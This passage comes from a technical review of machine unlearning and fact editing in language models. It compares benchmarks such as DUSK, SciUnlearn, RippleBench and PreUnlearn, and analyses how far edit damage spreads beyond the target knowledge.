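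The measurement was meant to explain a failed edit with Adaptive RMU, a method that works like RMU but scales the target activation to the size of the original one. With Wikipedia text as the retain set and the edit at layer 7, Adaptive RMU cut Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 23.7%, about what guessing would give, while general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 55.0%. The edit was then tried at 29 layers with WMDP's own retain sets instead. At 26 of them, biology accuracy stayed within two points of where it began. At the other three, biology accuracy fell, but general knowledge also fell, to between 29% and 38%.

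Dang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the shared n-grams. But RMU's two loss terms would conflict on papers from neighbouring subjects even if the papers shared few phrases. The researchers also kept the settings from the Wikipedia experiments, including a retain weight of 1,200, which may be too strong when the retain set is so close to the target. The experiment shows that a retain set near the target can block an edit, but it does not establish that literal overlap is the reason.

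## What happens to shared facts when one source is removed?

DUSK, the benchmark behind the earthquake example, tests whether current methods can remove one source without losing the facts it shares with others. Jeung and colleagues tried nine method settings. Each one removed a large part of the shared facts and left a large part of the facts found only in the removed document.

### Five documents about invented professors

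The benchmark describes 120 fictional professors, so a model can learn about them only from the benchmark's text. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each professor, covering details such as department, office number and favourite theorem. It then turned these into profiles in five styles: a career timeline, a magazine feature, an interview, a news report and a list.

Sixty professors appear in all five documents, in a different style each time. For example, every document mentions that Professor Tadao Miyashimizu's hobby is ikebana, or Japanese flower arranging. Each document also covers 12 professors who appear in no other document, and it describes each of them in all five styles. The model is therefore trained on five profiles of every professor, shared or not.

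Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on all five documents and then edited it to remove the first. Half of the 120 profiles in that document are about professors whom the other four documents also describe, so the model should keep the facts about them. They compared the edited model with one fine-tuned in the same way on only those four documents.

Six of the nine settings use gradient ascent or NPO, alone or with a retain loss. The retain loss is either ordinary training on the retain set or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that set. The other three settings are RMU, task vectors and TAU. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model. TAU applies gradient ascent to the most strongly memorised passages and then does the same subtraction.

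The scores below use ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's answer. The last column averages the scores on six general tests of knowledge, reasoning, arithmetic, truthfulness and bias.

| Model | Facts only in the removed document | Facts in all five documents | Facts only in other documents | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
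| Retrained reference | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |

Retraining without the document lowered the model's score on the shared facts by 0.3 points. Gradient ascent lowered it by 47.9, so nearly all of that drop comes from the method rather than from the document's removal. NPO and RMU did less damage but left much more of the material they were meant to remove. Across all nine settings, the score on shared facts was at most 74.0, and the score on facts unique to the removed document was at least 24.3. TAU lost more on the shared facts (65.1 points) than on the facts it was meant to remove (56.3 points).

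Retain losses did not solve the problem, even though the retain set contained every shared professor in four other styles and so trained the model directly on the facts it should keep. Adding ordinary training on the retain set to gradient ascent raised the score on shared facts from 50.7 to 63.7, but it also raised the score on the facts to be removed from 24.3 to 38.2. With NPO, the same addition lowered the score on shared facts from 73.4 to 54.4, probably because this version ran for four passes over the data and plain NPO ran for three.

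The edits removed the document's wording more effectively than its facts. Jeung and colleagues gave each model the start of a passage from the removed document and scored how much its continuation overlapped with the real text. The original model scored 0.64, the retrained reference scored 0.35, and seven of the nine edited models scored below the reference. A model that scores well below the reference has lost more than a correct removal would take. These seven models had therefore lost too much of the document's wording while retaining too many of its facts. Jeung and colleagues instead treat the lowest overlap as the best result.

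General tests showed little of the damage to shared facts. Under gradient ascent, the average score on these tests was three points below the reference, while the score on shared facts had almost halved. The average included a larger drop on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy was 12.5% compared with 26.8% for the reference.

### How much of the damage comes from the design?

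Jeung and colleagues stopped each edit after the first pass in which the score on facts unique to the other documents fell below 70. The original model scored 88.7 on those facts, so the rule guarantees a loss of more than 18 points. The scores therefore cannot show whether a gentler edit would have preserved those facts. The rule was meant to compare the methods at similar levels of damage, but the researchers checked the score only once per pass, so the final scores ranged from 50.7 to 69.6.

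The stopping rule does not refer to shared facts, so their loss is more informative. In all nine settings, the score on shared facts ended further below the reference than the score on facts unique to the other documents. The gap for NPO was 24.9 points on shared facts and 15.2 on unique facts, and for gradient ascent it was 47.6 and 32.3.

This comparison also gives a rough idea of how much of the damage occurs because facts are shared. The professors unique to the other documents do not appear in the removed document, so an edit can harm the model's answers about them only because they generally resemble the target or because the edit damages the model broadly. In eight of the nine settings, the loss on these professors was more than half as large as the loss on shared facts. The extra loss on shared facts ranged from 3.5 points for RMU to 30.7 for TAU. An obvious cause is that the forget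 set contains profiles of the shared professors, so the edit trains the model directly against their facts.

Another limit of the benchmark is that every shared fact appears in all five documents, so the results cannot show whether a fact found in two sources is easier to damage than one found in five. The model also learned the facts by fine-tuning on a few hundred short profiles. A well-known fact may appear thousands of times in pretraining data, in very different contexts, and could be harder to remove. Jeung and colleagues acknowledge that invented profiles lack the variety of real text, and that real removal requests rarely come with such clearly defined forget and retain sets.

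### Scientific claims learned in pretraining

One experiment uses real scientific papers instead of relying on fine-tuned facts. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) aimed to make models forget claims that later research has retracted or disproved. Their benchmark, SciUnlearn, uses papers from Dolma, an open training corpus for the OLMo models, and covers 170 claims from 76 computer science papers, 127 from 78 medical papers and 141 from 91 retracted papers.

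GPT-5 extracted the claims and wrote eight questions about each one. The researchers checked the questions against OLMo-3-7B's answers and split those that passed into two halves, which cover the same claims in different ways. They edited the model with one half and tested it on both. The aim was subject removal on the scale of a single claim, so a model that has lost the claim should also fail the questions held back from the edit. Forgetting that spreads from one half to the other means the edit has worked, so it is not spillover in the sense used so far.

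The loss of accuracy mostly did not spread beyond the questions used for the edit. One method, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. On the computer science papers, it lowered OLMo's accuracy from 94.2% to 58.2% on the questions used for the edit, but only from 89.2% to 88.2% on the held-back questions. That edit trained a small add-on to the weights. Editing all the weights gave almost the same result, with accuracy of 55.6% on the questions used for the edit and 87.1% on the held-back questions.

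Results on the true-or-false questions suggest the change may have been superficial. After the same edit, the model got 67% of the questions used for the edit wrong, but none of the 101 held-back questions wrong. In the examples that Paul and colleagues print, each claim comes with one true statement and one false one. If most of the true statements were used for the edit and most of the false ones were held back, the model could produce this pattern simply by learning to answer "false".

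Paul and colleagues nevertheless found some computer science papers for which the model made errors on both halves. They trained three methods on each half, and such papers appeared in all six settings. The same few papers were also repeatedly among those with the most errors. The researchers conclude that the effect depends on the paper and not on the algorithm, and they suggest that obscure papers are more vulnerable. In nine of twelve comparisons, papers with errors on both halves tended to have fewer citations than papers with errors only on the half used for the edit. The comparisons used either a paper's own citations or a total that also counts the citations of the papers citing it. Paul and colleagues' explanation is that other texts repeat a well-known paper's claims many times, so one edit does not easily dislodge them, while the model's knowledge of an obscure paper has less support.

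The idea is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. Errors after the edit were counted as forgetting, even though the unedited model already missed 10.8% of the questions in one half. In the three settings that held back that half, accuracy on it stayed within one point of its starting level, so most of the errors there could have existed before the edit. Papers with more questions also have more chances to show an error in both halves, and the ten papers with the most errors averaged 27.6 questions each, about twice the average for the set.

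The method also made a large difference in other parts of the benchmark. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama-3-8B answered correctly after edits with gradient difference or with NPO plus a retain loss.

| Llama-3-8B | Questions used for the edit | Held-back questions on the same claims | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers, unedited | 71.9 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| Gradient difference | 55.8 | 56.1 | 63.9 |
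| NPO with retain loss | 26.7 | 15.4 | 47.3 |
| Retracted papers, unedited | 84.6 | 76.2 | 64.8 |
| Gradient difference | 67.9 | 75.4 | 64.7 |
| NPO with retain loss | 33.1 | 12.8 | 51.1 |

On the same claims and the same model, one method left the answers to the held-back questions intact, while the other removed most of the correct ones. The effect also depends on the model. On the medical papers, NPO with a retain loss slightly raised OLMo's accuracy on the held-back questions. Llama's wider forgetting came with a loss of 14 to 17 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so at least part of it was broad damage. Llama's accuracy on the retained medical questions rose at the same time, but the retain loss could use those same questions, so the rise is poor evidence that the edit stayed localised.

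DUSK and SciUnlearn seem to conflict. In DUSK, edits damaged facts about professors who were not in the removed document, while in SciUnlearn most edits did not affect the same claim when it appeared in a new question. The strength of the edits probably explains part of the difference. Paul and colleagues chose their settings to avoid unnecessary loss of retained knowledge, whereas the stopping rule in DUSK lets an edit continue until such a loss occurs. The forget sets also differ, since DUSK uses whole profiles and SciUnlearn uses short question-answer pairs. In both experiments, the change did not match the knowledge that the researchers wanted to remove.

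### Benchmarks that keep the two sets apart

Most evaluations could not have detected the loss of shared facts, because their forget and retain sets have no facts in common. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) criticised this practice in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, finding that 82% of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 used separate forget and retain questions. An edited model can do well on such a test by learning to tell the two kinds of question apart, but real questions often involve both kinds of knowledge.

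The first experiment used prompts that joined two questions from TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies. One question was about an author the model should forget, and the other was about an author it should remember. A retrained model invented an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. A model edited by preference optimisation, which trains it to prefer refusals on the forget set, gave a single refusal to both questions. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect prompts about the forget set and then corrupts them, left the whole prompt intact, and the model answered both questions. On average, both methods did well on questions about remembered authors asked alone, but much worse when these were paired with questions about forgotten authors. Gradient ascent scored lower on the separate questions but was hardly affected by the pairing.

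The second experiment involved RMU and the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Thaker and colleagues took ordinary multiple-choice questions from MMLU and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the forget set. The right answer was still there, and the unedited model generally did slightly better on the altered questions. The RMU model had scored within about a point of the unedited model on the original questions, but on the altered ones its accuracy fell by about 28 points, to near the level of guessing.

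A method can pass TOFU without changing the model. A filter that refused to answer whenever the question or the response contained a forgotten author's full name scored at least 99.7% on the forget questions and 100% on the retain questions. The filter works because the author's name appears in nearly every TOFU question or its answer, and no author is in both the forget and retain sets.

These experiments support the claim that testing on separate sets can make a method look better than it is. Unlike DUSK, however, they do not test shared facts. The paired questions combine knowledge from both sets in one prompt, but the two authors have no facts in common, so an edit could pass this test and still erase facts that appear in both sets of documents.

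Several of the same researchers extended the idea in *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), which joined forget and retain questions for TOFU, WMDP, a Harry Potter benchmark and a benchmark about famous people. They compared each edited model's answer to the retain question with the unedited model's answer. On the Harry Potter questions, gradient ascent scored 0.31 when the retain question came alone and 0.14 when it was joined to a forget question. Scores on the famous-people benchmark fell by a similar factor or more. But *BLUR* does not report how the unedited model scores on the joined questions. Any model may answer more briefly when given two questions, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with unlearning.

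Hu and colleagues also tested altered options with inserted terms drawn from a list of keywords in the forget set, instead of always using "SARS-CoV-2". The effect was smaller than before, but RMU's accuracy on MMLU still fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while the methods based on gradient ascent and NPO held steady. The weakness therefore appears to be specific to how RMU edits the model, and a result for one method should not be generalised to all of them.

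Overlap between sources can also undo an edit later. Hu and colleagues trained edited models further on harmless text that did not contain the answers to the test questions. After gradient ascent on the Harry Potter material, the edited model's answers had an overlap score of 0.29 with the unedited model's. Further training on a passage about Harry Potter himself raised the score to 0.49, general text about wizards and magic raised it to 0.35, and meaningless filler text left it unchanged. A developer who removes one source and then trains the model on related sources may bring back some of what the edit suppressed.

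### Hidden overlap in existing benchmarks

Some existing benchmarks contain shared facts that their scoring does not account for. MUSE, a widely used unlearning benchmark, has one part built on BBC news and another on the Harry Potter books. *EvoMU* (2026), which tests unlearning methods on both parts, describes the news part as "disjoint forget, retain, and holdout sets". The sets contain different articles, but news articles often repeat each other's facts. In the Harry Potter part, the retain set consists of fan-wiki pages about the novels the model is supposed to forget.

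Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, measured how many facts the forget and retain sets share. They used a relation-extraction model to turn each text into simple facts of the form "Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School", then looked for identical facts in both sets. Of 24,763 facts in the news forget set, 31.7% also appeared in the retain set. For the books, it was 33.7% of 41,123 facts. These figures are approximate because exact matching misses facts that the extraction model words differently, and two identical entries can mean different things in context.

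The overlap distorts the scores because the benchmark counts a correct answer as a failure to forget even when the retain set also supports it. The ROUGE score for remembering the forget set was 26.1% with the shared facts included and 19.7% without them. An edit that destroys shared facts, as those in DUSK did, would score better on this measure than one that preserves them. Jiang and colleagues also estimate that MUSE's questions cover only 0.8% of the facts in the news forget set and 7.1% of those in the books forget set.

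Excluding shared facts from the forgetting score makes it fairer, but a benchmark still has to test separately whether the model kept them. It may also need to test whether supposedly forgotten facts can still be inferred from related ones. Wei, Niu and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) that treating facts as isolated items misses such cases.

Researchers still rely mostly on the older benchmarks. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) calls MUSE and TOFU the "two gold-standard unlearning benchmarks", and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) tests its method on both as well as on WMDP. The criticism does not apply equally to all of them. As *Forget What Comes Next* points out, TOFU's makers generated the forgotten and remembered authors from the same list of attributes, so an edit has to tell apart people with very similar biographies. This makes TOFU a demanding test of whether an edit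 damages similar text, but it does not test what happens to shared facts.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* makes the retention test harder in a different way. When the target is the Challenger disaster, its questions include the year of the shuttle's first flight and the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the seabed, which shares only the name. These questions measure how damage changes with distance from the target. A model can fail them even when the forget set never mentions the facts they test.

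## How far from the edited text does the damage reach?

Damage from an edit tends to be worst on text that closely resembles the target and to shrink on more distant subjects. Experimental results conflict on how quickly the damage shrinks with distance and whether the editing method or the choice of forget set matters more. The Challenger questions covered a few distances from one target. RippleBench, a benchmark built from Wikipedia, covers nearly a thousand distances from 584 topics in hazardous biology.

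### The ripple curve

RippleBench starts from the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. A language model named the topic that each question tests, such as anthrax or gene drives, which gave 584 different topics. A search program then ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest in meaning to each topic by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. The language model extracted five to ten facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions based on them. Removing faulty items left 352,961 different questions.

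An article's distance from a topic is its place in the ranking. For influenza B virus, the first ten places include influenza A and the H3N2 strain, and rhinovirus comes between 50 and 100. Herd immunity and DNA sequencing come between 250 and 500. Beyond 500 the list reaches unrelated articles, such as one on a cyberattack against the British Library. The ripple curve plots the accuracy that the model has lost at each distance $d$:

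$$\Delta(d)=\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(d)-\text{acc}_{\text{edited}}(d)$$

Some loss at short distances may be intended, because WMDP edits are meant to remove a subject and influenza A arguably belongs to it. RippleBench has no retrained reference model, so the curve measures how much the model changed but not how much of that change is error.

The designers tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, using edited models that another research group had released. All eight lost the most accuracy near the target and less with distance, though the shape of the decline varied. Gradient difference and TAR, a method designed to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge, suppressed the target most strongly and also did the most damage far from it. Representation rerouting and PB&J, which redirect or remove particular activations, stayed close to the original accuracy on distant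 topics. The designers conclude that all eight methods cause "non-trivial" losses far from the target, but that conclusion fits the results for representation rerouting and PB&J poorly.

The curve also changes during the edit. The released models included eight checkpoints per method, saved at successive stages. Accuracy fell steadily across RMU's checkpoints. With ELM, which trains a model to behave like one that never knew the subject, accuracy dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered. Two developers using the same method could therefore get different ripple curves if they stopped at different points.

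To check the distance scale, the designers asked crowd workers which of two topics was closer to a third. Workers agreed with the scale's ranking 85 to 97% of the time when one topic was among the ten nearest and the other was far away, but no more often than chance when both were far away. The scale therefore separates close topics from distant ones, but small differences at the far end mean little.

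A bigger problem is that the edits target all 584 topics at once, while the benchmark measures distance from each topic separately. An article that is 400 places from influenza may be five places from Ebola. RippleBench counts its questions at both distances, and the average question appears at between seven and eight distances. Some of the loss plotted at 400 therefore comes from articles close to another target, so the curve probably overstates the damage at long distances. The designers mention the option of counting each question only at its smallest distance, but they chose to keep the repeats.

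The correct answers are also unbalanced, with 82% being B or C. The designers argue that this doesn't affect the curve because both models answer the same questions, but that holds only if the edit doesn't change the model's preference among the letters. A badly damaged model would score 44% if it always chose C and 10% if it always chose A.

### Right next to the target

Edited models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on RippleBench's questions about topics one place away. The designers call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and suggest that the methods suppress particular wording while leaving the underlying concepts largely intact. If so, the same edit can be both too narrow, leaving the model able to answer questions very close to the dangerous ones, and too broad, damaging answers about harmless subjects. Paul and colleagues' edits to scientific claims were also too narrow,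 since they mostly failed to carry over to new questions about the same claim.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. It is the difference between an edited model's accuracy on WMDP and on RippleBench. People wrote WMDP's questions from research papers, while a language model wrote RippleBench's from Wikipedia articles, which may have made RippleBench's easier. Any difference in difficulty that existed before the edit is part of the gap. The crowd workers found that question quality did not change with distance, but they compared generated questions only with each other, not with WMDP's. The gap also shrinks considerably when the horizontal axis shows embedding similarity instead of rank, because even the nearest article can be some way from the topic.

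### A hundred different targets

The RippleBench edits all targeted one subject, whereas Su, Shah and Le (2026) varied the target in *PreUnlearn*. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten clusters by subject and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, ten sets per cluster. They edited Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B separately for every forget set, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL.

Su and colleagues measured damage using perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss per token. A perplexity ratio of 2 means a text is twice as hard for the model to predict after the edit as before. They calculated this ratio for the forget set, for other passages from the same cluster, and for passages from the other nine clusters. In all six combinations of model and method, the average ratio was highest on the forget set and lowest on the other clusters.

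To compare damage across edits of different strength, they define a collateral damage ratio for a forget set $f$ and an evaluation set $e$:

$$\rho_{f,e}=\frac{\log\left(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\right)}{\log\left(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\right)}$$

The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss, so $\rho$ is the rise in loss on the evaluation text divided by the rise in loss on the target. A value of 0 means that the edit did not raise loss on the evaluation text, and 1 means that it raised loss equally on both. Above 1, the edit raised loss more on the evaluation text than on the text it was meant to remove.

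The table applies this to the averages for gradient ascent on Llama. It also gives the same edited models' results on a multiple-choice quiz that Su and colleagues wrote from the passages.

| Text tested | Perplexity ratio | Rise in loss | $\rho$ | Quiz accuracy before | Quiz accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 1.65 | 1 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same cluster | 3.80 | 1.34 | 0.81 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
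| Other clusters | 2.42 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

These values of $\rho$ are only an illustration, because the study computes the ratio for each pair of forget set and evaluation set, and an average of ratios generally differs from a ratio of averages.

In these results, the damage to text about unrelated subjects was more than half as large as the damage to the target. A model retrained without the 50 Wikipedia passages would handle other subjects almost exactly as before, so if the aim is source removal, nearly all of the damage to unrelated text is error. This experiment ran gradient ascent without a retain loss, which makes it a worst case. NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity on the forget set by only 5 to 65%.

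The damage looks milder when measured by quiz accuracy, which fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same cluster and about 2.9 on the others. As a fraction of the drop on the forget set, that is 0.39 for the same cluster and 0.31 for the others. The model had become much worse at predicting the wording of distant passages but had lost few of the answers. It still answered about half the questions on the passages it was supposed to forget. Su and colleagues ran the quiz for only this combination of model and method.

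The ratio $\rho$ ignores the size of the damage, so an edit that barely changes the model can score the same as one that severely damages it. The ratio is also unstable when the edit is weak. If perplexity on the forget set rises by 5%, $\rho$ is 0.41 when perplexity on other text rises by 2%, and 0.61 when it rises by 3%.

### Predicting the damage before the edit

Testing 100 forget sets takes 100 edits, so Su and colleagues tried to predict $\rho$ from the texts alone. They described each pair of forget set and evaluation set with 80 numbers covering the length and vocabulary of the passages, how tightly each set clusters, and how far apart the two sets lie. They then trained three standard prediction models (ridge regression, random forests and boosted decision trees) on the measured results.

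They tested these prediction models in two ways. In the first, they left out one of nine clusters at a time, trained on forget sets from the other eight, and predicted the damage from forget sets in the missing one. In the second, they predicted the damage from a tenth cluster that they had kept aside throughout. The table gives both scores for the model that did best in the first test. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in damage that the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

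| Edited model and method | Nine clusters, each left out in turn | Tenth cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The predictions for UNDIAL carried over well to the tenth cluster, while those for gradient ascent lost much of their accuracy. Su and colleagues highlight the best prediction model in each test. This gives higher scores, but a developer could not know in advance which model would do best on a new subject. For gradient ascent on Qwen, boosted trees scored 0.87 in the first test and 0.26 in the second.

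The distance between the centres of the forget set and the evaluation set in embedding space was by far the strongest predictor of damage, with closer sets showing more. Differences in length and vocabulary between the sets also helped predict damage, as did properties of the forget set, such as how similar its passages were to one another. Properties of the evaluation set alone were less predictive.

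In some cases, a predictor that used only the centres did about as well as one that used all 80 numbers. On Llama, the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage for UNDIAL was 0.60 with the centres alone and 0.59 with all 80 numbers. For NPO, the extra numbers raised it from 0.35 to 0.56. The UNDIAL figures seem to conflict with another part of the paper, which reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both models under what appears to be the same test. Until this discrepancy is explained, the method is best used to decide which edits to check first. A developer with several candidate forget sets could at least begin by testing the subjects closest to each one.

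### Well-connected facts

Distance from the target does not account for differences within it. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) asked whether a fact's links to other facts affect its chance of surviving an edit. They built a network of characters, places and objects from the seven Harry Potter books, linking those that appeared together. A second network, built from Wikipedia articles, covered US senators from 2000 to 2010.

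Their entanglement score belongs to a question about a fact. It is

$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_{n\in N_x}\text{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

where $N_x$ is the set of entities that the question $x$ names, $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often it names entity $n$, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of links between $n$ and the nearest of a few central entities. Suppose a question names one central character, one character directly linked to a central character, and one two links away. Its score is $1+0.85+0.72=2.57$. A question that names only the last character scores 0.72.

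Shah and colleagues tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters on 1,200 prompts per subject. Before unlearning, the models were more likely to answer high-scoring questions correctly, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The researchers then applied two unlearning methods. The first, WHP ("Who's Harry Potter"), retrains the model to replace specific continuations with generic ones. It weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. The second combined gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. After this method, the correlation was negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, from −0.14 to −0.25, so better-connected facts were more likely to be missing.

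Shah and colleagues' explanation is that a well-connected fact shares parameters with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent updates those parameters repeatedly. This is plausible, but a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in whether the model recalls a fact, so the score is a weak predictor for any one question.

They also tried to show that the link is causal by rewriting questions to change their scores while asking for the same fact. Rewriting low-scoring questions to name more entities raised correct answers from 11% to 69% after WHP, and lowered them from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. Lowering the scores of high-scoring questions had the opposite effects. This is strong evidence that the wording matters, but weaker evidence about how the model stores the facts, because a question that names a specific bill instead of "the legislation" contains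 an extra clue. It also contains more names from the forget set, which gradient ascent has trained the model to handle badly.

Another of their results conflicts with this. Questions phrased as if from an authority, such as a Hogwarts records official, had the highest average entanglement scores, yet after gradient ascent the models answered them correctly more often than the plain versions in all eight combinations. For the seven-billion-parameter Llama model on Harry Potter, correct answers rose from 9.0% with the plain versions to 25.3% with the authority phrasing. The phrasing therefore affects recall in ways that the entanglement score does not capture.

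All of these questions are about the target, so the study measures uneven forgetting rather than spillover. Still, it gives a reason to test the central facts of a subject separately from the obscure ones, because testing only one kind could give a very inaccurate estimate of how much the model has forgotten.

### Neighbouring facts in fact editing

Fact editing changes one statement at a time, so the facts most closely related to it are easy to identify. Some of them should change with the edit and others should not, as with Prince's new sibling. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of fact with five editing methods, including ROME, on the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. They made one edit at a time and then asked the model about the related facts.

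On average, the methods lost 64.7% of the neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same, counting a fact as lost only if the model had it right before the edit and wrong after it. They correctly updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed with the edit, so unwanted changes were about as common as wanted ones. AlphaEdit had the highest loss, 71.2%, although it restricts its updates to directions that leave a stored sample of other facts untouched. That protection seems not to have reached the edit's immediate neighbours.

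Huang and colleagues also grouped the edits by how closely the neighbouring facts sat together in the model's internal space. Edits destroyed more of these facts when they were more tightly packed. Facts whose keys lay closer to the key of the edited fact were also damaged more. The researchers treat both patterns as correlations because they compared naturally occurring neighbourhoods and did not change the spacing themselves.

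Some of this damage is predictable for ROME, because its keys for two facts about the same person are almost identical. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) made pairs of edits to a single subject and found that the second often undid the first. This happened with ROME and two similar methods, but much less when the edits concerned different subjects.

An edit can also damage neighbouring facts that have a different subject but share the edited fact's original answer. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (Baghel, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an edit that makes Honda the producer of the iPad also wrongly changes the producer of the iPhone 11. Including one such neighbour in the editing objective, with its correct answer, reduced this kind of damage by up to six percentage points.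 The improvement is modest, and the developer has to know which neighbours to protect.

Some edits also reach facts that seem to have nothing to do with the target. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, give the example of a change to a political fact that alters the model's answer about music. They tried to predict such effects from the unedited model. Their score for two facts is the cosine similarity of the activations that the two prompts produce at one middle layer:

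$$\text{CLaRE}(i,j)=\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

A score near 1 means the model represents the two facts in nearly the same direction. Across three models and five editing methods, the score had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with how much an edit to the first fact changed the model's output on the second. The correlation for an older score based on gradients was 0.31 to 0.69.

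These correlations are probably higher than a developer would see in practice. Baser and colleagues chose their 1,000 pairs per model to cover a wide range of effect sizes, which makes any correlation look stronger than it would among randomly chosen pairs. A shift in the output also doesn't necessarily change the answer. The score is most useful for choosing which of thousands of facts to check after an edit, since it needs only one partial pass through the model per fact.

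How researchers score the neighbours affects all of these results. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines ZsRE, a standard set of questions for testing fact edits. Before any edit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers agreed with the reference answers on about 33% of the questions meant to detect damage. Even within that third, the model's answer matched the reference word for word only 0.5% of the time. Comparing the edited model with the reference answers would therefore show heavy damage even if the edit changed nothing. Huang and colleagues' rate avoids this by counting only facts that the model had right before the edit, although a rule requiring exact wording could still count a rephrased correct answer as a loss. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, which needs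 no reference answer.

### Does the pattern belong to the method or to the forget set?

RippleBench concludes that the ripple curve is a property of the unlearning method. It repeats the ELM edit on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a compressed version of Yi-34B, and the RMU edit on Zephyr. The curves were nearly identical to those for Llama. If this holds generally, a developer could measure a method's curve on one model and expect much the same on another. But the evidence covers only two of the eight methods, and for RMU only one additional model.

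Su and colleagues instead emphasise the forget set, arguing that the same method with the same settings does different amounts of damage depending on the target. For gradient ascent on Llama, they report a 2.15-fold difference between the largest and smallest effects across the 100 forget sets. But the paper also gives 2.15 as the ratio of the average effect on the forget sets (5.20) to that on the other clusters (2.42). The figure probably describes that ratio, so it is poor evidence of how much the forget sets differ. Better evidence comes from their comparison of every pair of clusters under NPO and UNDIAL, in which some targets caused wider damage than others and some subjects were easier to harm.

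The studies disagree mostly because they varied different things. RippleBench always targeted hazardous biology, so it could not have detected an effect of the forget set. PreUnlearn varied both the target and the method, and the method made a large difference. On Qwen, gradient ascent multiplied perplexity on the forget set by 12.85, while the other two methods multiplied it by at most 1.65. Both studies therefore support the view that the method largely determines the size of the damage. They also agree that distance matters, since PreUnlearn's best predictor, the gap between the two sets of text, is close to what RippleBench plots on its horizontal axis.

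Their results for different base models are harder to reconcile. With the same settings, gradient ascent did far more damage to the forget set on Qwen than on Llama, whereas RippleBench found almost no difference between models. The choice of measure may explain part of this discrepancy, because multiple-choice accuracy can't fall much further once a model is guessing, while perplexity can rise without limit under gradient ascent. ELM's results may also vary less between models because it trains towards a defined behaviour. RippleBench's comparison across models did not include gradient ascent, so it cannot resolve the discrepancy.

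Similarity of meaning may also be the wrong way to measure distance from the edited text for some targets. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model unlearned private details, forgetting spread to details that push the model's parameters in similar directions during training (a correlation of 0.73). Links such as who had emailed whom did not predict where forgetting spread (−0.04).

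Separating the two influences would require applying one method to several unrelated subjects and measuring the damage at many distances from each. RippleBench's question-writing process works for any subject. Its designers have built a second question set from 100 school-level topics in ten fields, including history, physics and geography, but they used it only to check the quality of the questions with human readers.

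## Why does an edit to one body of text change behaviour on another?

Since all texts share a model's parameters, changing them for one text can change the output on others, and the size of the effect depends on the texts' gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases. Gradient ascent on a forget set $F$ moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta+\eta\,g_F$, where $g_F$ is the gradient of the loss on the forget set and $\eta$ is the step size. *Confess What You Know* (2026) uses a first-order approximation to estimate what one such step does to the loss on other data $D$:

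$$L_D(\theta+\eta\,g_F)-L_D(\theta)\approx \eta\; g_F\cdot g_D$$

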